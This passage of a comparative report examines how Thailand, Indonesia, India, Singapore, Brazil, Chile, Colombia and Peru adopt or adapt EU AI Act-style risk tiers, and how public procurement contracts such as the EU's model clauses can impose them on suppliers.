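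The draft act that ETDA released in July 2026 returns part of the decision to central government. According to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026), it would prohibit systems that use subliminal techniques to manipulate thinking and behaviour, and systems that cause unfair discrimination on a broad scale by processing irrelevant data. A new national AI committee could add bans by announcement. High-risk systems would be those that a royal decree designates as affecting national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. The cabinet issues royal decrees in the king's name, without a vote in parliament.

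The EU also lets its executive change the high-risk list, but within tighter limits. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight areas that lawmakers chose, and the Parliament and the Council can block the change. Only new legislation can add a ban to Article 5. The Thai arrangement is faster, and a committee could respond to a new kind of abuse within weeks, but it is also more open to lobbying and neglect. The high-risk tier would be empty until the cabinet issued its first decree, however detailed the tier's duties were.

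A further decree could require companies to notify the regulator of certain systems, register them or obtain a licence before using them. Baker McKenzie (2026) counts four categories in the draft, including one for licensing and one for transparency duties covering chatbots, deepfakes and generative AI. A licence would be stricter than what the AI Act requires for most high-risk uses, since providers of the systems listed in Annex III normally assess their own compliance.

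Tilleke & Gibbins say that ETDA's draft follows the AI Act in particular among its foreign models, and some details support this. Deployers of high-risk systems would have to keep operating logs for at least six months, the same minimum as in Article 26 of the AI Act. Nothing about AI requires a six-month period, so two drafters would be unlikely to choose it independently. The discrimination ban probably comes from the EU too. Article 5 forbids social scoring that leads to bad treatment in contexts unrelated to the one the data came from, and the Thai reference to "irrelevant data" looks like a shorter version of the same idea.

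The high-risk fields, however, differ from the EU's. They mostly concern infrastructure and public safety, and omit employment, education and credit, which are all in Annex III. A retailer in Bangkok could rank job applicants with AI and probably face no high-risk duties. Yet if the tool marked down women with career breaks across thousands of applications, and the regulator considered those breaks irrelevant to the job, the discrimination ban might apply. A tool subject to almost no specific duties could then be prohibited without ever entering the high-risk tier, where someone would have had to test it for bias.

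The draft is tougher than it first looks because it would impose strict liability. Those responsible for an AI system would be jointly liable for the damage it caused, even if no one had been careless. The only defences would be force majeure, the victim's own conduct or compliance with an official order. A rejected applicant in Bangkok would still have to prove that the tool caused damage, but not that the Singapore developer or the retailer had done anything wrong. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, this liability does not depend on the tier. A company would therefore gain less from arguing that its system belongs in a lower tier, a tactic the Saudi tiers do nothing to discourage.

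The AI Act has no equivalent. The Commission proposed separate rules on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software, but they compensate for harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not for being unfairly rejected for a job.

Administrative fines in the Thai draft range from 1 million to 5 million baht. The maximum, roughly €130,000, is less than a hundredth of the AI Act's €15 million ceiling for high-risk breaches, and it does not rise with turnover. For a large foreign company, the regulator's other powers matter more. With the minister's approval, the regulator could ask a court to suspend a service or order a recall and, if the provider refused to comply, to have internet service providers block the system in Thailand. Foreign providers would also need a local representative,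 in some cases one who accepts unlimited liability on their behalf. The EU's AI Office can only partly reach a firm in Singapore with no EU office, and the Thai drafters have tried to avoid the same problem.

The public hearing ran until 14 August, and the draft still has to pass the cabinet and parliament. The draft would also require certain terms in some government AI contracts, which could bind suppliers even before a decree names their systems as high-risk.

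### Indonesia: EU examples and Indonesian data categories

Indonesia's government chose to govern AI by presidential regulation, which needs no vote in parliament. The draft of 27 January 2026 builds on nine ethical principles in a 2023 ministerial circular and adds three risk tiers. Noer and Putra, two fellows at Universitas Gadjah Mada, say in *Consolidation Without Completion* (2026) that the classification is modelled on the EU AI Act.

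The draft's top tier, unacceptable risk, covers AI uses that threaten users' safety and human rights, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq. An appendix gives examples: social scoring that decides who gets access to services, and real-time face recognition used in public places to monitor people's movements without a legal basis. Both have counterparts in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

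The last four words of the Indonesian face recognition example seem to let any legal basis lift the ban, so a government that wanted to watch a protest could create one. The EU bans live face recognition by police, with a few exceptions that the Act defines and a requirement for prior authorisation. But the Indonesian ban is broader in who it covers, since it is not limited to the police and would apply to a shopping centre that tracked visitors.

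Indonesia's high-risk tier covers any system that may significantly affect human rights, safety, essential public services, employment, health, education, law enforcement, access to finance or another sensitive area. Most of these areas appear in Annex III, which also names specific uses within each, while the Indonesian list names only the areas. The tier also covers any system that uses "specific personal data", a category that includes health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal financial data.

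The personal-data test comes from Indonesia's 2022 data-protection law, not the AI Act's list, and it covers many more systems. Annex III deliberately excludes bank fraud detectors from the EU's high-risk tier. In Indonesia the same detector would be high-risk because it uses personal financial data, and so, on a literal reading, would a budgeting app. A CV-ranking tool in Jakarta would be high-risk under the employment heading alone if its effect on applicants counted as significant.

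The draft sets out areas and data types without naming products, so companies would be the first to judge how it applies to them. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, writing about a version of the draft labelled 2025, describe questionnaires on how a company detects bias, explains decisions and protects privacy. The company would complete these and periodically submit them to the relevant ministry, which is more than Saudi Arabia asks for because the answers go to the government. But the ministry would see only what the company chose to write, so it would learn of problems mainly through complaints. The draft also provides for these, with mediation between the person complaining and the company.

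The penalties are unclear. The law firm Makarim & Taira S.'s *Limiting the Unlimited* (2026) notes that the draft does not expressly provide for sanctions, yet the firm's diagram of the monitoring procedure ends with sanctions for companies that take no corrective action. These may be penalties under other laws, which continue to apply. For example, high-risk systems already need an impact assessment where the data-protection law requires one. Ministries, institutions and companies would have two years to prepare, so even if the draft were signed promptly, there would be little to enforce before late 2028.

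Noer and Putra defend this light touch. They argue that a punitive regime would be nearly impossible to run because regulators are still building the capacity to supervise AI and the country relies on foreign AI tools and cloud services that its jurisdiction barely reaches. Their argument is stronger because the EU postponed its high-risk rules when it lacked the necessary authorities and standards. But it justifies weak enforcement more easily than it justifies the EU's labels. If nobody can check whether a system is high-risk, honest companies mostly learn from the label what the government worries about.

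Heru Sutadi, who heads a technology policy institute in Jakarta, made a milder version of this criticism in ANTARA's *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer says* (2026). He thought the direction was right but that Indonesia still lacked technical standards and AI audits. In February the software industry group BSA (2026) raised different concerns, about the draft's definition of AI, its risk categories and its incident reporting, and asked for more consultation.

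### Has the president signed it?

As of 31 October 2026, Indonesia's government was still formulating its AI roadmap and ethics guidelines and was relying on existing law in the meantime, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026).

Indonesia's communications ministry first planned to release the roadmap, a companion regulation on AI development, by mid-2025, then in October. The Jakarta Post's *AI rules pushed to 2026 as govt charts next move* (2025) quoted the minister, Meutya Hafid, promising it for early 2026. In June 2026 the newspaper's *Govt under pressure from US Big Tech as AI rules near launch* reported that large American technology companies were pressing the government as the rules neared release. In late July the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, said that the ministries had finished their review and that the text awaited the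 president's approval, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026). Three months later the president had still not approved it.

Noer and Putra attribute the delay to slow coordination among ministries, because several provisions reach into areas that other ministries regard as their own. The American companies may also be partly responsible.

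Officials have described a stricter regime than the January draft contains. In August Patria told a conference that high-risk applications would need risk assessments from the design stage, disclosures about the model, notices to users and labels on generated content (Kurniawan 2026, *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*). Extra safeguards for healthcare and finance were in preparation. Either the text has changed since January or Patria described requirements not yet in it. Patria was also worried about AI agents that carry out transactions without human approval. These agents are hard to classify by sector, because the same agent might book a flight and move a customer's savings.

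In September, EngageMedia's *Usulan Perubahan dan atau Penambahan Kelompok Masyarakat Sipil untuk Pelaporan Insiden KA* (2026) gathered civil society groups' proposals on AI incident reporting for the rules that would follow the regulation. The government plans a full AI law once the presidential regulation is in place, so the January tiers may become a first draft of that law.

Some other Asian countries, including South Korea and Vietnam, have already enacted general AI laws. South Korea's law, which sets low fines, took effect in January 2026. Vietnam's followed on 1 March and has high, medium and low tiers. Vietnamese providers classify their own systems, as Indonesian companies would, but under a statute.

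### India and Singapore decline the model

India's electronics ministry published its AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The expert committee that drafted them concluded that the country does not currently need a separate AI law, because existing laws on information technology, data protection, consumer rights and crime can deal with many of the risks. The government would amend these laws where they are inadequate. One of the seven guiding principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation takes priority over caution.

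The committee still recommended a risk assessment framework, but one specific to India and based on evidence of actual harm. It also recommended a national database of AI incidents to supply that evidence. Officials would first find out what goes wrong and then decide which uses need special rules, whereas EU lawmakers listed the dangerous uses in advance, partly from experience and partly from foresight. India's approach would avoid burdening uses that turn out to be harmless and copying a European list into a country where, for instance, errors in identifying welfare recipients may do more damage than errors in ranking CVs.

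The weak point of an incident database is that it records only what people notice and report. A woman in Mumbai whose job application an algorithm ranks last will usually receive a rejection or no answer, and has no reason to suspect software. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, the employer must tell her that it used a high-risk system in the decision. Without a similar duty, India's database will probably record car crashes, deepfakes and chatbot scandals far better than it records discrimination. A low count of hiring complaints would then be poor evidence that hiring tools are safe.

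India is willing to impose binding rules on companies where it sees a specific harm. In February 2026 the ministry amended existing internet rules to make platforms label AI-generated audio and video. The requirement resembles the EU's transparency rules, but it is part of a regulation for online platforms and does not depend on a risk tier.

Singapore has published voluntary AI frameworks since January 2019. The second edition of its general framework, published in 2020, supplied much of the ASEAN guide's method, including the degrees of human involvement. Singapore added frameworks for generative AI in 2024 and for AI agents in January 2026. None has a prohibited tier or a fixed high-risk list, and none sets penalties for companies that ignore it. In 2023, the country's media and technology regulator said it was not looking at regulating AI at that point and needed to learn how people used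 the technology before deciding whether to do more.

Singapore's economic interest supports the same conclusion. It hosts the regional offices of many technology companies, but its market is too small to make them follow its own rulebook, so it has tried to make its voluntary tools fit other countries' standards. In 2023 the regulator and the US standards institute NIST published a document that maps Singapore's AI testing framework, AI Verify, onto NIST's framework, so that a company could do much of the work for both at once. Competition explains this better than imitation does, since Singapore compared its rules with what exporters face elsewhere and picked the least burdensome arrangement that foreign buyers might still trust.

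Like India, Singapore passes narrow laws when it sees a particular danger. In October 2024 its parliament banned manipulated audio and video of election candidates during campaigns, and in 2025 it passed a workplace fairness law that prohibits discrimination in hiring on grounds such as sex and age. That law applies whether a manager or software screens the applicants. An applicant whom the CV tool marked down for a career break would argue that the treatment was unequal, and no court would first have to decide whether the tool was high-risk.

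Despite Singapore's restraint, the firm that makes the tool has to meet legal duties abroad. From December 2027 it must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties for any new version it sells in Madrid. If the current drafts became law, it would also face strict liability in Thailand, and it would have to file a questionnaire in Jakarta and consider whether its tool could break any Malaysian statute. The tool could then be high-risk in Spain and Indonesia, possibly low-risk in Malaysia, and either banned or outside the high-risk tier in Thailand.

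## Tiers in bills, decrees and court rules: Latin America

Brazil's Congress has debated AI risk tiers since 2023 without enacting them. But binding tiers have applied to the country's courts since July 2025, under rules that share a chapter heading, several terms and many details with the bill in Congress. An agency that needs rules quickly can copy a bill before it passes. Chile and Colombia also have tiered bills. Peru already has tiers in force, in a government decree issued under a short AI statute.

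### Brazil: the fight over the high-risk list

A commission of jurists drafted most of Bill 2338 in 2022, and the Senate's president, Rodrigo Pacheco, filed it in May 2023. The bill would ban systems of "excessive risk", such as those that use subliminal techniques to harm people. High-risk systems would need an algorithmic impact assessment and safeguards against bias. The high-risk list includes recruitment, so the Singapore firm's CV-ranking tool would be high-risk in Brazil, as it is in the EU.

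The jurists very probably worked from the Commission's 2021 proposal, since their text, like the proposal, banned social scoring only by public authorities. The EU handles medical devices and vehicles through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I of its AI Act. The Brazilian bill has no counterpart to that annex, so the jurists put health applications and self-driving vehicles directly on the high-risk list. They set the maximum fine at 2% of Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais (about €8 million) per infringement, the same figures as in Brazil's 2018 data-protection law, the LGPD.

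Brazil's Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 after nearly 200 proposed amendments, as Brasil de Fato (2024), a left-wing news outlet, reported. An earlier attempt to vote in committee had failed because of lobbying by technology companies and the National Confederation of Industry and resistance from the right, according to the outlet. Much of the bargaining was over what counts as high-risk. To get a deal, the rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, deleted two provisions on "information integrity" at the opposition's request. One would have made a system's classification depend partly on whether it endangered reliable information, free expression or the democratic process. The final text also left social media recommendation algorithms off the high-risk list.

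A commentator quoted by Brasil de Fato thought the deletion might make little difference, because information integrity remained one of the bill's founding principles. That seems optimistic. A principle may influence how a judge reads the law, but only the high-risk label triggers an impact assessment. Companies had little reason to fight over Saudi Arabia's tiers, which cost them almost nothing, so their lobbying in Brasília suggests that they expected the high-risk list to be expensive.

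In comments on a 2024 draft, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), a group of digital-rights organisations, and its allies had already asked the Senate to restore part of the original list. They also criticised the draft's treatment of facial recognition by police and its "surprisingly permissive" provisions on autonomous weapons.

The Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB) took nearly the opposite view of the July 2024 draft. It called the bill extremely complex and argued that the law should set general principles and provide agile enforcement, because rules tied to technical standards soon go out of date. The EU amended its list of bans early on, which partly supports this argument. But a law made of principles leaves each company to rate its own systems, which was the weakness of the ASEAN guide. Brazil's lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, had passed a short principles-based bill in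 2021, so the two houses have long had different ideas of what an AI law should be.

### Two years in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) of the Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023 scheduled hearings from June to September 2025. At one hearing, researcher Dora Kaufman went through the bill article by article. In slides published by the Câmara dos Deputados, she singled out the articles on impact assessments, certification and a database run by the authority, and the chapter on supervision.

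Those are roughly the parts that give the EU's label its force, so the Senate's text borrowed much more than the names of the tiers. It also added provisions, including a library of software that the authority would offer to help developers label synthetic content. If the Chamber cuts the articles Kaufman flagged to simplify the bill, the list could survive without the means of checking it.

In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses had agreed on a text (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Ribeiro was still writing his report (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*). Motta had a procedural reason to want a deal first, since the Senate gets the last word on any changes the Chamber makes to the bill.

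The following month Congress postponed the vote until after the October elections, which Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) said left companies in legal limbo. The bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The bill would also require AI developers to pay copyright holders, which gives technology companies another reason to oppose it.

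The government has sent Congress a companion bill to set up the National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), the network of regulators that would enforce the tiers. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that reorganise executive agencies, so a senator's bill was a weak legal basis for the network. A commentary in Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2026), a business newspaper, warned that the framework might undermine the legal certainty it promises if the Chamber passes it unchanged.

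General resistance to EU models doesn't explain the delay. On 3 December 2026 the Chamber passed a bill on competition in digital markets that resembles the EU's Digital Markets Act, despite opposition from large American technology companies, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Câmara dos Deputados aprova regulação econômica das big techs* (2026). The AI bill affects many more industries, and the two houses have not settled their differences over it. A new Congress takes office in February 2027, when the Chamber's rules require it to shelve many unfinished bills. Bills from the Senate are exempt, so Bill 2338 should survive.

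### The courts' own tiers

The National Justice Council (CNJ) oversees the administration and discipline of Brazil's judiciary. Its *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) replaced a 2020 resolution on AI in the courts. It sorts uses of AI into three groups, and courts had until March 2026 to bring their existing tools into line with it.

| Tier | Main uses | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
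| Excessive risk | Tools whose results no human can review; predicting crime or reoffending from personality or behaviour to justify a ruling; ranking people to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are; recognising emotions from biometric data | Ban. A court that finds such a tool in use must discontinue it and record why |
| High risk | Profiling people's behaviour; weighing evidence; deciding whether facts amount to a crime; reaching conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts; monitoring people by face or other biometrics | Safeguards before use, an impact assessment, regular audits |
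| Low risk | Sorting and summarising files; finding precedents; drafting text on a judge's instructions; transcription; anonymising documents | Periodic review |

Suppose a passenger sues an airline in Recife over a delayed flight. If the judge decides that the airline owes 5,000 reais and asks a language model to write up her reasons, the use is low-risk because she makes the decision and checks the final text. If she uploads the file and asks the model who should win and how much the passenger should get, the use is high-risk, because the resolution puts conclusions about how the law applies to specific facts in that tier, expressly including the calculation of damages.

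The same model can therefore be low risk for one prompt and high risk for the next. The resolution bars judges from using private or external generative AI for any high-risk purpose. A judge with her own chatbot subscription may therefore use it for the first request, if she has been trained and enters no confidential case data, but not for the second.

An outsider would have trouble telling which request she made. When a judge drafts a ruling with generative AI, the court's internal system must log this use automatically, but the judge decides whether the ruling mentions it. Courts must tell the public in general terms that their services use AI, but the passenger may never learn that a model suggested the amount.

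The court that develops or buys a tool classifies it, much as a provider does in the EU. But a National Committee on AI in the Judiciary can reclassify it, on its own initiative or in response to a reasoned request, and must publish a technical report when it does. Saudi Arabia's Principles contain no such procedure. Other checks are open to outsiders:

- Courts publish the conclusions of impact assessments on Sinapses, the judiciary's platform for AI models.
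- If there are signs of a rights violation, the bar association, public prosecutors and other entitled bodies can see the full assessments and ask the committee to consider an audit.
- High-risk facial recognition needs the committee's approval before a court develops it, with a plan that deals with bias by race, social condition and place of residence.
- Courts must report adverse events to the committee within 72 hours.

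Only judges and CNJ staff vote on the committee, so the judiciary largely supervises itself. Representatives of the bar, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society may speak but not vote.

The resolution is weakest on penalties. Under Article 40, the committee monitors breaches "without disciplinary character", although it can set deadlines for correction and refer a case to the body with power to act. That referral may have more effect than it appears to. Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, describes a tradition in which Brazilian judges and court staff comply with the CNJ's instructions at once and rarely ask how binding they are.

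Ramos also shows that judges can be penalised for ignoring the CNJ's rules. In February 2025 the council censured a judge who had let a prosecutor insult a victim and a defence lawyer during a trial, partly because he had ignored its protocol on gender. It suspended the penalty because he had retired on health grounds. The protocol began as a recommendation in 2022 and became mandatory a year later. A judge's private exchange with a chatbot would be harder to prove than this conduct, which took place in open court before witnesses.

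Brazilian scholars disagree about how far the CNJ should regulate. Ramos values the council's role but worries that administrative rules can steer how judges reason, which he calls "guided free conviction". Spohr and Fontanela (2025), in *Uso da inteligência artificial pelo Poder Judiciário*, ask whether regulating generative AI by resolution violates the principle of legality, which requires a basis in statute. Monteiro and Lins, in *Governança algorítmica no Judiciário*, trace the resolution's foundations to the LGPD, which gives at least the resolution's data rules a statutory basis. The legality objection seems weaker for rules about how courts run their own tools than it would be for rules binding private companies.

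### How the bill reached the courts before it became law

The resolution's recitals mention neither the EU nor Bill 2338, and the text cites ISO and NIST for security standards. Its references alone would suggest that the EU had played no part.

The resolution's wording suggests that it drew on Brazil's AI bill. Its Chapter III has the same title as Chapter III of the 2024 Senate draft that the digital-rights groups annotated, "Da categorização dos riscos" ("On the categorisation of risks"). Both texts call the banned tier "excessive risk", where the EU uses "unacceptable". The resolution's criteria for updating the high-risk list also closely match those in the 2023 bill, including a system's low transparency and how easily someone could identify the people in its data. The CNJ (2025) dated one revised draft 13 December 2024, three days after the Senate vote. The drafters were therefore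 working while the Senate's text was in the news, though the timing alone doesn't prove that they borrowed from it.

Some details are closer to the AI Act. The CNJ's low-risk list includes all four situations in which Article 6(3) exempts a listed system, and one entry refers to decision patterns "or deviations" from them, as the Act does. The high-risk entry on applying the law to "concrete facts" resembles Annex III's wording on the administration of justice. The CNJ therefore very probably used the final AI Act too, directly or through someone else's summary.

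The CNJ changed the EU rules it borrowed. In the EU, the four situations are exceptions that a provider claims for itself, while in Brazil's courts they are part of a published list that the committee can revise. The CNJ's ban on recognising emotions is stricter than the EU's, which covers only workplaces and schools. Its high-risk entry on applying the law is probably looser, because it covers only tools that reach a conclusion, while Annex III covers tools that assist a judge in applying the law to facts.

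This is the clearest evidence in the region that a bill can shape conduct before it is enacted. There is much less evidence about private companies. They have lobbied over Bill 2338, which suggests that they take it seriously but does not show that they have begun to follow it.

### Election rules and data protection

Two other Brazilian bodies have imposed binding rules on companies without using risk tiers. In February 2024 the Superior Electoral Court banned deepfakes in election campaigns and required labels on other AI-generated campaign material. Startupi described the court's demands on companies for the 2026 elections as immediate and severe. Like Singapore's parliament, the court regulated a specific danger close to an election and did not need to decide how risky a model was.

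In July 2024 the data-protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilian users' posts and set a daily fine of 50,000 reais for noncompliance. It let Meta resume at the end of August, after the company agreed to inform users and make it easier for them to object. The ANPD had no AI statute to enforce, so it relied on the LGPD. Bill 2338 would have the ANPD coordinate the new supervisory system, so a company preparing for the bill is already dealing with the authority that would regulate it.

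The LGPD also partly protects a job applicant in São Paulo whom the CV tool rejects. She can ask for a review of a decision based solely on automated processing, but the law does not guarantee that a person will do it. If a recruiter approves the tool's shortlist with one click, the employer can argue that the decision was not solely automated. In June 2026 a Chamber committee approved a separate consumer bill that would add a right to human review and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Some of the larger bill's content could therefore become law before its tiers do.

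### Chile: four tiers and a list still to be written

President Gabriel Boric's government sent Chile's Congress an AI bill in May 2024, and legislators merged it with one that deputies had filed the year before. The government's text has four tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and no evident risk. Its bans include one on the untargeted scraping of facial images, which was not in the EU's 2021 proposal, so the drafters had evidently seen a later version of the AI Act.

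Chile's bill would let companies classify their own systems and sell them without the EU's conformity assessment or any other certificate or formal check. The bill defined high risk in general terms and left the list of uses to a later regulation, which the science ministry would issue on an expert council's proposal. The Singapore firm therefore could not tell from the bill whether its CV tool would be high-risk in Chile. Thailand's draft has a similar gap.

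The penalties are more definite. The original bill set fines of up to 20,000 of Chile's monthly tax units, roughly $1.5 million, for using a banned system. The new data-protection agency would impose them, but it has almost no enforcement record because the December 2024 law that created it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026.

The Chamber of Deputies passed an amended version of the bill in October 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Boric left office in March 2026, and his successor, José Antonio Kast, did not write the bill. Chilean presidents largely control the pace of legislation by declaring bills urgent. Public buyers in Chile can put AI conditions in their tender terms without waiting for the Senate.

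### Colombia: a funded policy and bills that expire

Colombia adopted a national AI policy in February 2025 through CONPES, the council that approves the government's main policy documents. The policy assigns 106 actions to public bodies up to 2030, including work on ethics and risk, with a budget of about 479 billion pesos. It can require a ministry to produce a guide or a study, but it cannot make a private employer test a hiring tool.

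The government filed a bill for that purpose in July 2025. It has four levels of risk, from "critical", which it would ban, down to low. A series of earlier AI bills from members of Congress, some with their own tiers, had lapsed. This is common because the constitution requires a bill to get its first debate within the legislative year and to pass within two years. The July 2025 bill therefore needed a first debate by June 2026 and had to pass by June 2027. Brazil's bill can stay pending much longer, which gives other institutions more time to borrow from it.

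Colombian judges and regulators also acted before Congress. In 2023 a judge in Cartagena asked ChatGPT questions while deciding a case about medical costs for a child with autism. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in August 2024. It did not forbid such use, but it told the judiciary's governing council to issue guidelines. The guidelines, issued that December, mostly restate principles from the ruling, such as transparency and the rule that AI must not replace human reasoning. The CNJ's resolution is easier to apply to a particular tool, but the Colombian principles are less likely to become outdated.

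Colombia's data-protection regulator, the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, issued instructions on AI in August 2024. They require an organisation to carry out a privacy impact study before using personal data in an AI system if the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people. The duty closely resembles one in the AI Act's high-risk tier, but it comes from data-protection law and covers only harms connected with personal data.

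### Peru: a statute, a decree and no fines of its own

Peru passed an AI law in July 2023. Its few articles promote AI for economic and social development and mention risk-based security standards as a principle. The tiers are in the regulation the government issued in September 2025. It bans uses such as manipulating people's decisions and predicting crimes by profiling, and lists high-risk uses, including hiring, credit and access to social programmes. Its duties phase in over one to four years, depending on the sector.

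Peru has a binding AI statute, but legislators never voted on the tiers, so a later government could rewrite the high-risk list by decree. Peru belongs in this comparison for that reason, and because its text is closer to Annex III than almost any other in the region.

Enforcement is the difficulty. CEPA, which counted 17 further AI bills in Peru, reported analysts' doubts that the country had the oversight capacity to carry out its promises. There are legal grounds for those doubts. The responsible body, the Secretariat of Government and Digital Transformation, sits within the prime minister's office and also promotes the use of AI. The 2023 statute sets no fines, and the 2025 regulation could not add them because Peru's general law on administrative procedure requires a statute to create any power to punish.

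If a retailer in Lima used the CV tool and it marked down women with career breaks, the Secretariat could ask questions and pass the case to another authority. The data-protection authority can fine companies up to about half a million soles, but it would have to show a breach of data law. The consumer protection agency might have no case, because a job applicant isn't a consumer. The "high-risk" label would mark the tool as deserving each authority's attention but would not give them any new sanctions.

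Peru could add fines to its statute with a short amendment, but it might still lack inspectors who can test a hiring model. Brazil's ANPD has experience and can impose fines, but it has no AI tiers to enforce.

Naming a regulator too early can leave a bill without one, as happened in Mexico. A 2024 bill by Senator Ricardo Monreal proposed unacceptable, high and low risk tiers and put the federal telecoms institute in charge, but Congress then abolished the institute as part of a wider constitutional reform. Deputies in Argentina have also filed tiered bills, but President Javier Milei's government favours deregulation, and they have made little progress.

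### Which channels carried the tiers

UNESCO is the most visible outside influence on AI policy in Latin America. Chile was the first country to complete its readiness assessment, a review of a country's laws, institutions and skills, and several neighbours followed. UNESCO also helped organise ministerial meetings in Santiago in October 2023 and Montevideo in October 2024, which produced joint declarations on AI ethics. These meetings probably encouraged governments to write bills, but they don't explain the bills' four tiers, because UNESCO's recommendation doesn't sort AI systems into risk tiers. A 2024 UNESCO consultation paper by the Colombian scholar Juan David Gutiérrez sets out nine approaches to regulating AI, one of which is risk-based.

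In March 2023, the EU launched a Digital Alliance with Latin America and the Caribbean in Bogotá, which provides for dialogue on digital regulation. Brazil's bill followed two months later and Chile's 14 months later. The alliance cannot be the source of the Brazilian tiers, because the jurists had finished their draft in December 2022. It may have helped the Chilean drafters, though they could have read the AI Act's public text without it. Coercion is an unlikely explanation, since none of this involved a threat or a conditional payment.

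Data protection is the better-documented channel. Spain's data authority has worked with its Latin American counterparts in the Ibero-American Data Protection Network since 2003. The network published recommendations on AI in 2019, before the Commission proposed its risk tiers. The EU recognised Argentina's data protection as adequate in 2003 and Uruguay's in 2012, and published a draft decision for Brazil in September 2025. Officials and lawyers in these countries have therefore spent years working with European concepts such as impact assessments and rights over automated decisions.

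Brazil's bill takes its fine ceilings from the LGPD, and both Brazil and Chile would give a data-protection authority a central role in enforcement. These choices do not come from the AI Act, which leaves member states to pick their own supervisors. They suggest that legislators built the EU's new tiers around regulators they had already created following an earlier European model. This could be an advantage, since these authorities have legal powers and some experience with automated decisions. But they are less well equipped to judge the safety of self-driving cars, which were also on Brazil's 2023 list.

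## Tiers in public procurement

A government without an AI law can still impose a risk tier on its suppliers. It sets conditions for a purchase, companies choose whether to bid, and the winner signs a contract that makes the conditions binding. If the supplier breaks them, the government can withhold payment, claim damages or end the contract. A retailer in Riyadh risks very little by ignoring Saudi Arabia's high-risk tier, but a Saudi ministry could attach penalties to the same tier by writing its requirements into a tender.

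Governments can sometimes demand more as buyers than as regulators. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, bars its members from requiring foreign companies to hand over the source code of mass-market software as a condition of selling it. The rule does not cover government procurement, so a ministry in Malaysia or Chile can still ask for the code when it buys software.

### From classification to delivery

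The buyer first decides how risky the use is. Because no legislature has done this, the buyer can borrow a list such as Annex III, fill in a questionnaire or rely on its own judgment. Officials have a reason to choose a low tier, since a high-risk label means more paperwork, fewer bidders and probably a higher price.

The buyer then states in the tender which documents bidders must submit and which duties they will take on. This has to happen before the award, because procurement law usually stops a buyer from later adding heavy obligations that the losing bidders could not price into their bids. The contract fixes the duties and the remedies. Finally, someone has to check what the supplier delivers. The buyer has the most leverage at this point, while it still owes the money, and loses much of that leverage once its staff depend on the system.

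### The EU's model clauses

The European Commission supports a network of public buyers that has drafted model contract clauses for AI. The network first shared a version in April 2023, revised it that September and later updated it to match the final AI Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* lists a full version for high-risk AI, a light version that buyers can adapt for other AI, and a commentary. The clauses are voluntary. The full version, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and not an official position.

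The high-risk version turns the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the Act into promises that the supplier makes to the buyer. Before delivery, the supplier sets up risk management, tests the system and hands over a technical file from which the buyer or a third party can judge compliance. The supplier also does the conformity assessment itself, in three steps:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the contract's requirements.
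2. It compares the technical file with the requirements for the AI system.
3. It checks that it designed and developed the system in the way the file describes.

Saudi Arabia's Principles call for a conformity assessment but do not describe the procedure, which a Saudi buyer could take from these clauses. The clauses can also take effect before the Act's high-risk duties do. A ministry in Madrid that signs them in December 2026 can enforce them immediately, a year before those duties apply.

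The light version covers much the same subjects, including risk management, data and human oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Model Contractual Clauses for procurement of non-high-risk AI systems*. The buyer chooses between the two versions. In *Final EU model contractual AI Clauses available*, the procurement scholar Sanchez-Graells expected most purchases to end up under the light version. Writing before the Act was final, he worried that if providers could assess their own risk level, buyers would game the choice of clauses as well. The final Act lets providers exempt themselves, so his concern still applies. It is stronger outside the EU, where a ministry that picks the light version contradicts no law.

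No buyer outside the EU is publicly known to have used the EU model clauses in a contract, though the clauses have attracted some interest. The Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement* sorts them by governance principle for American lawyers, and Colombia's procurement agency describes them in a 2026 study as part of the international background. Some use may have gone unnoticed, because a buyer could copy a few paragraphs without saying so and many governments do not publish their contracts.

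### A benefits-screening tool and a refused audit

Suppose the social affairs ministry of a country without an AI law wants software that flags housing benefit applications that look ineligible, for a caseworker to investigate. Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk systems, includes those that public authorities use to judge people's eligibility for essential benefits. The ministry therefore treats the tool as high-risk and attaches the EU's high-risk clauses to its tender, though it has to fill in much of their detail itself.

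| Clause | What the supplier must do | What the ministry has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management | Find and reduce risks, then judge whether what remains is acceptable | Its own limits, such as no rejection without a caseworker |
| Data | Check the data for gaps and bias, and for fit with the place of use | Local test cases, if the supplier trained the tool abroad |
| Accuracy | Meet the levels in an annex | The levels, here at most 2% of eligible applicants wrongly flagged in any group |
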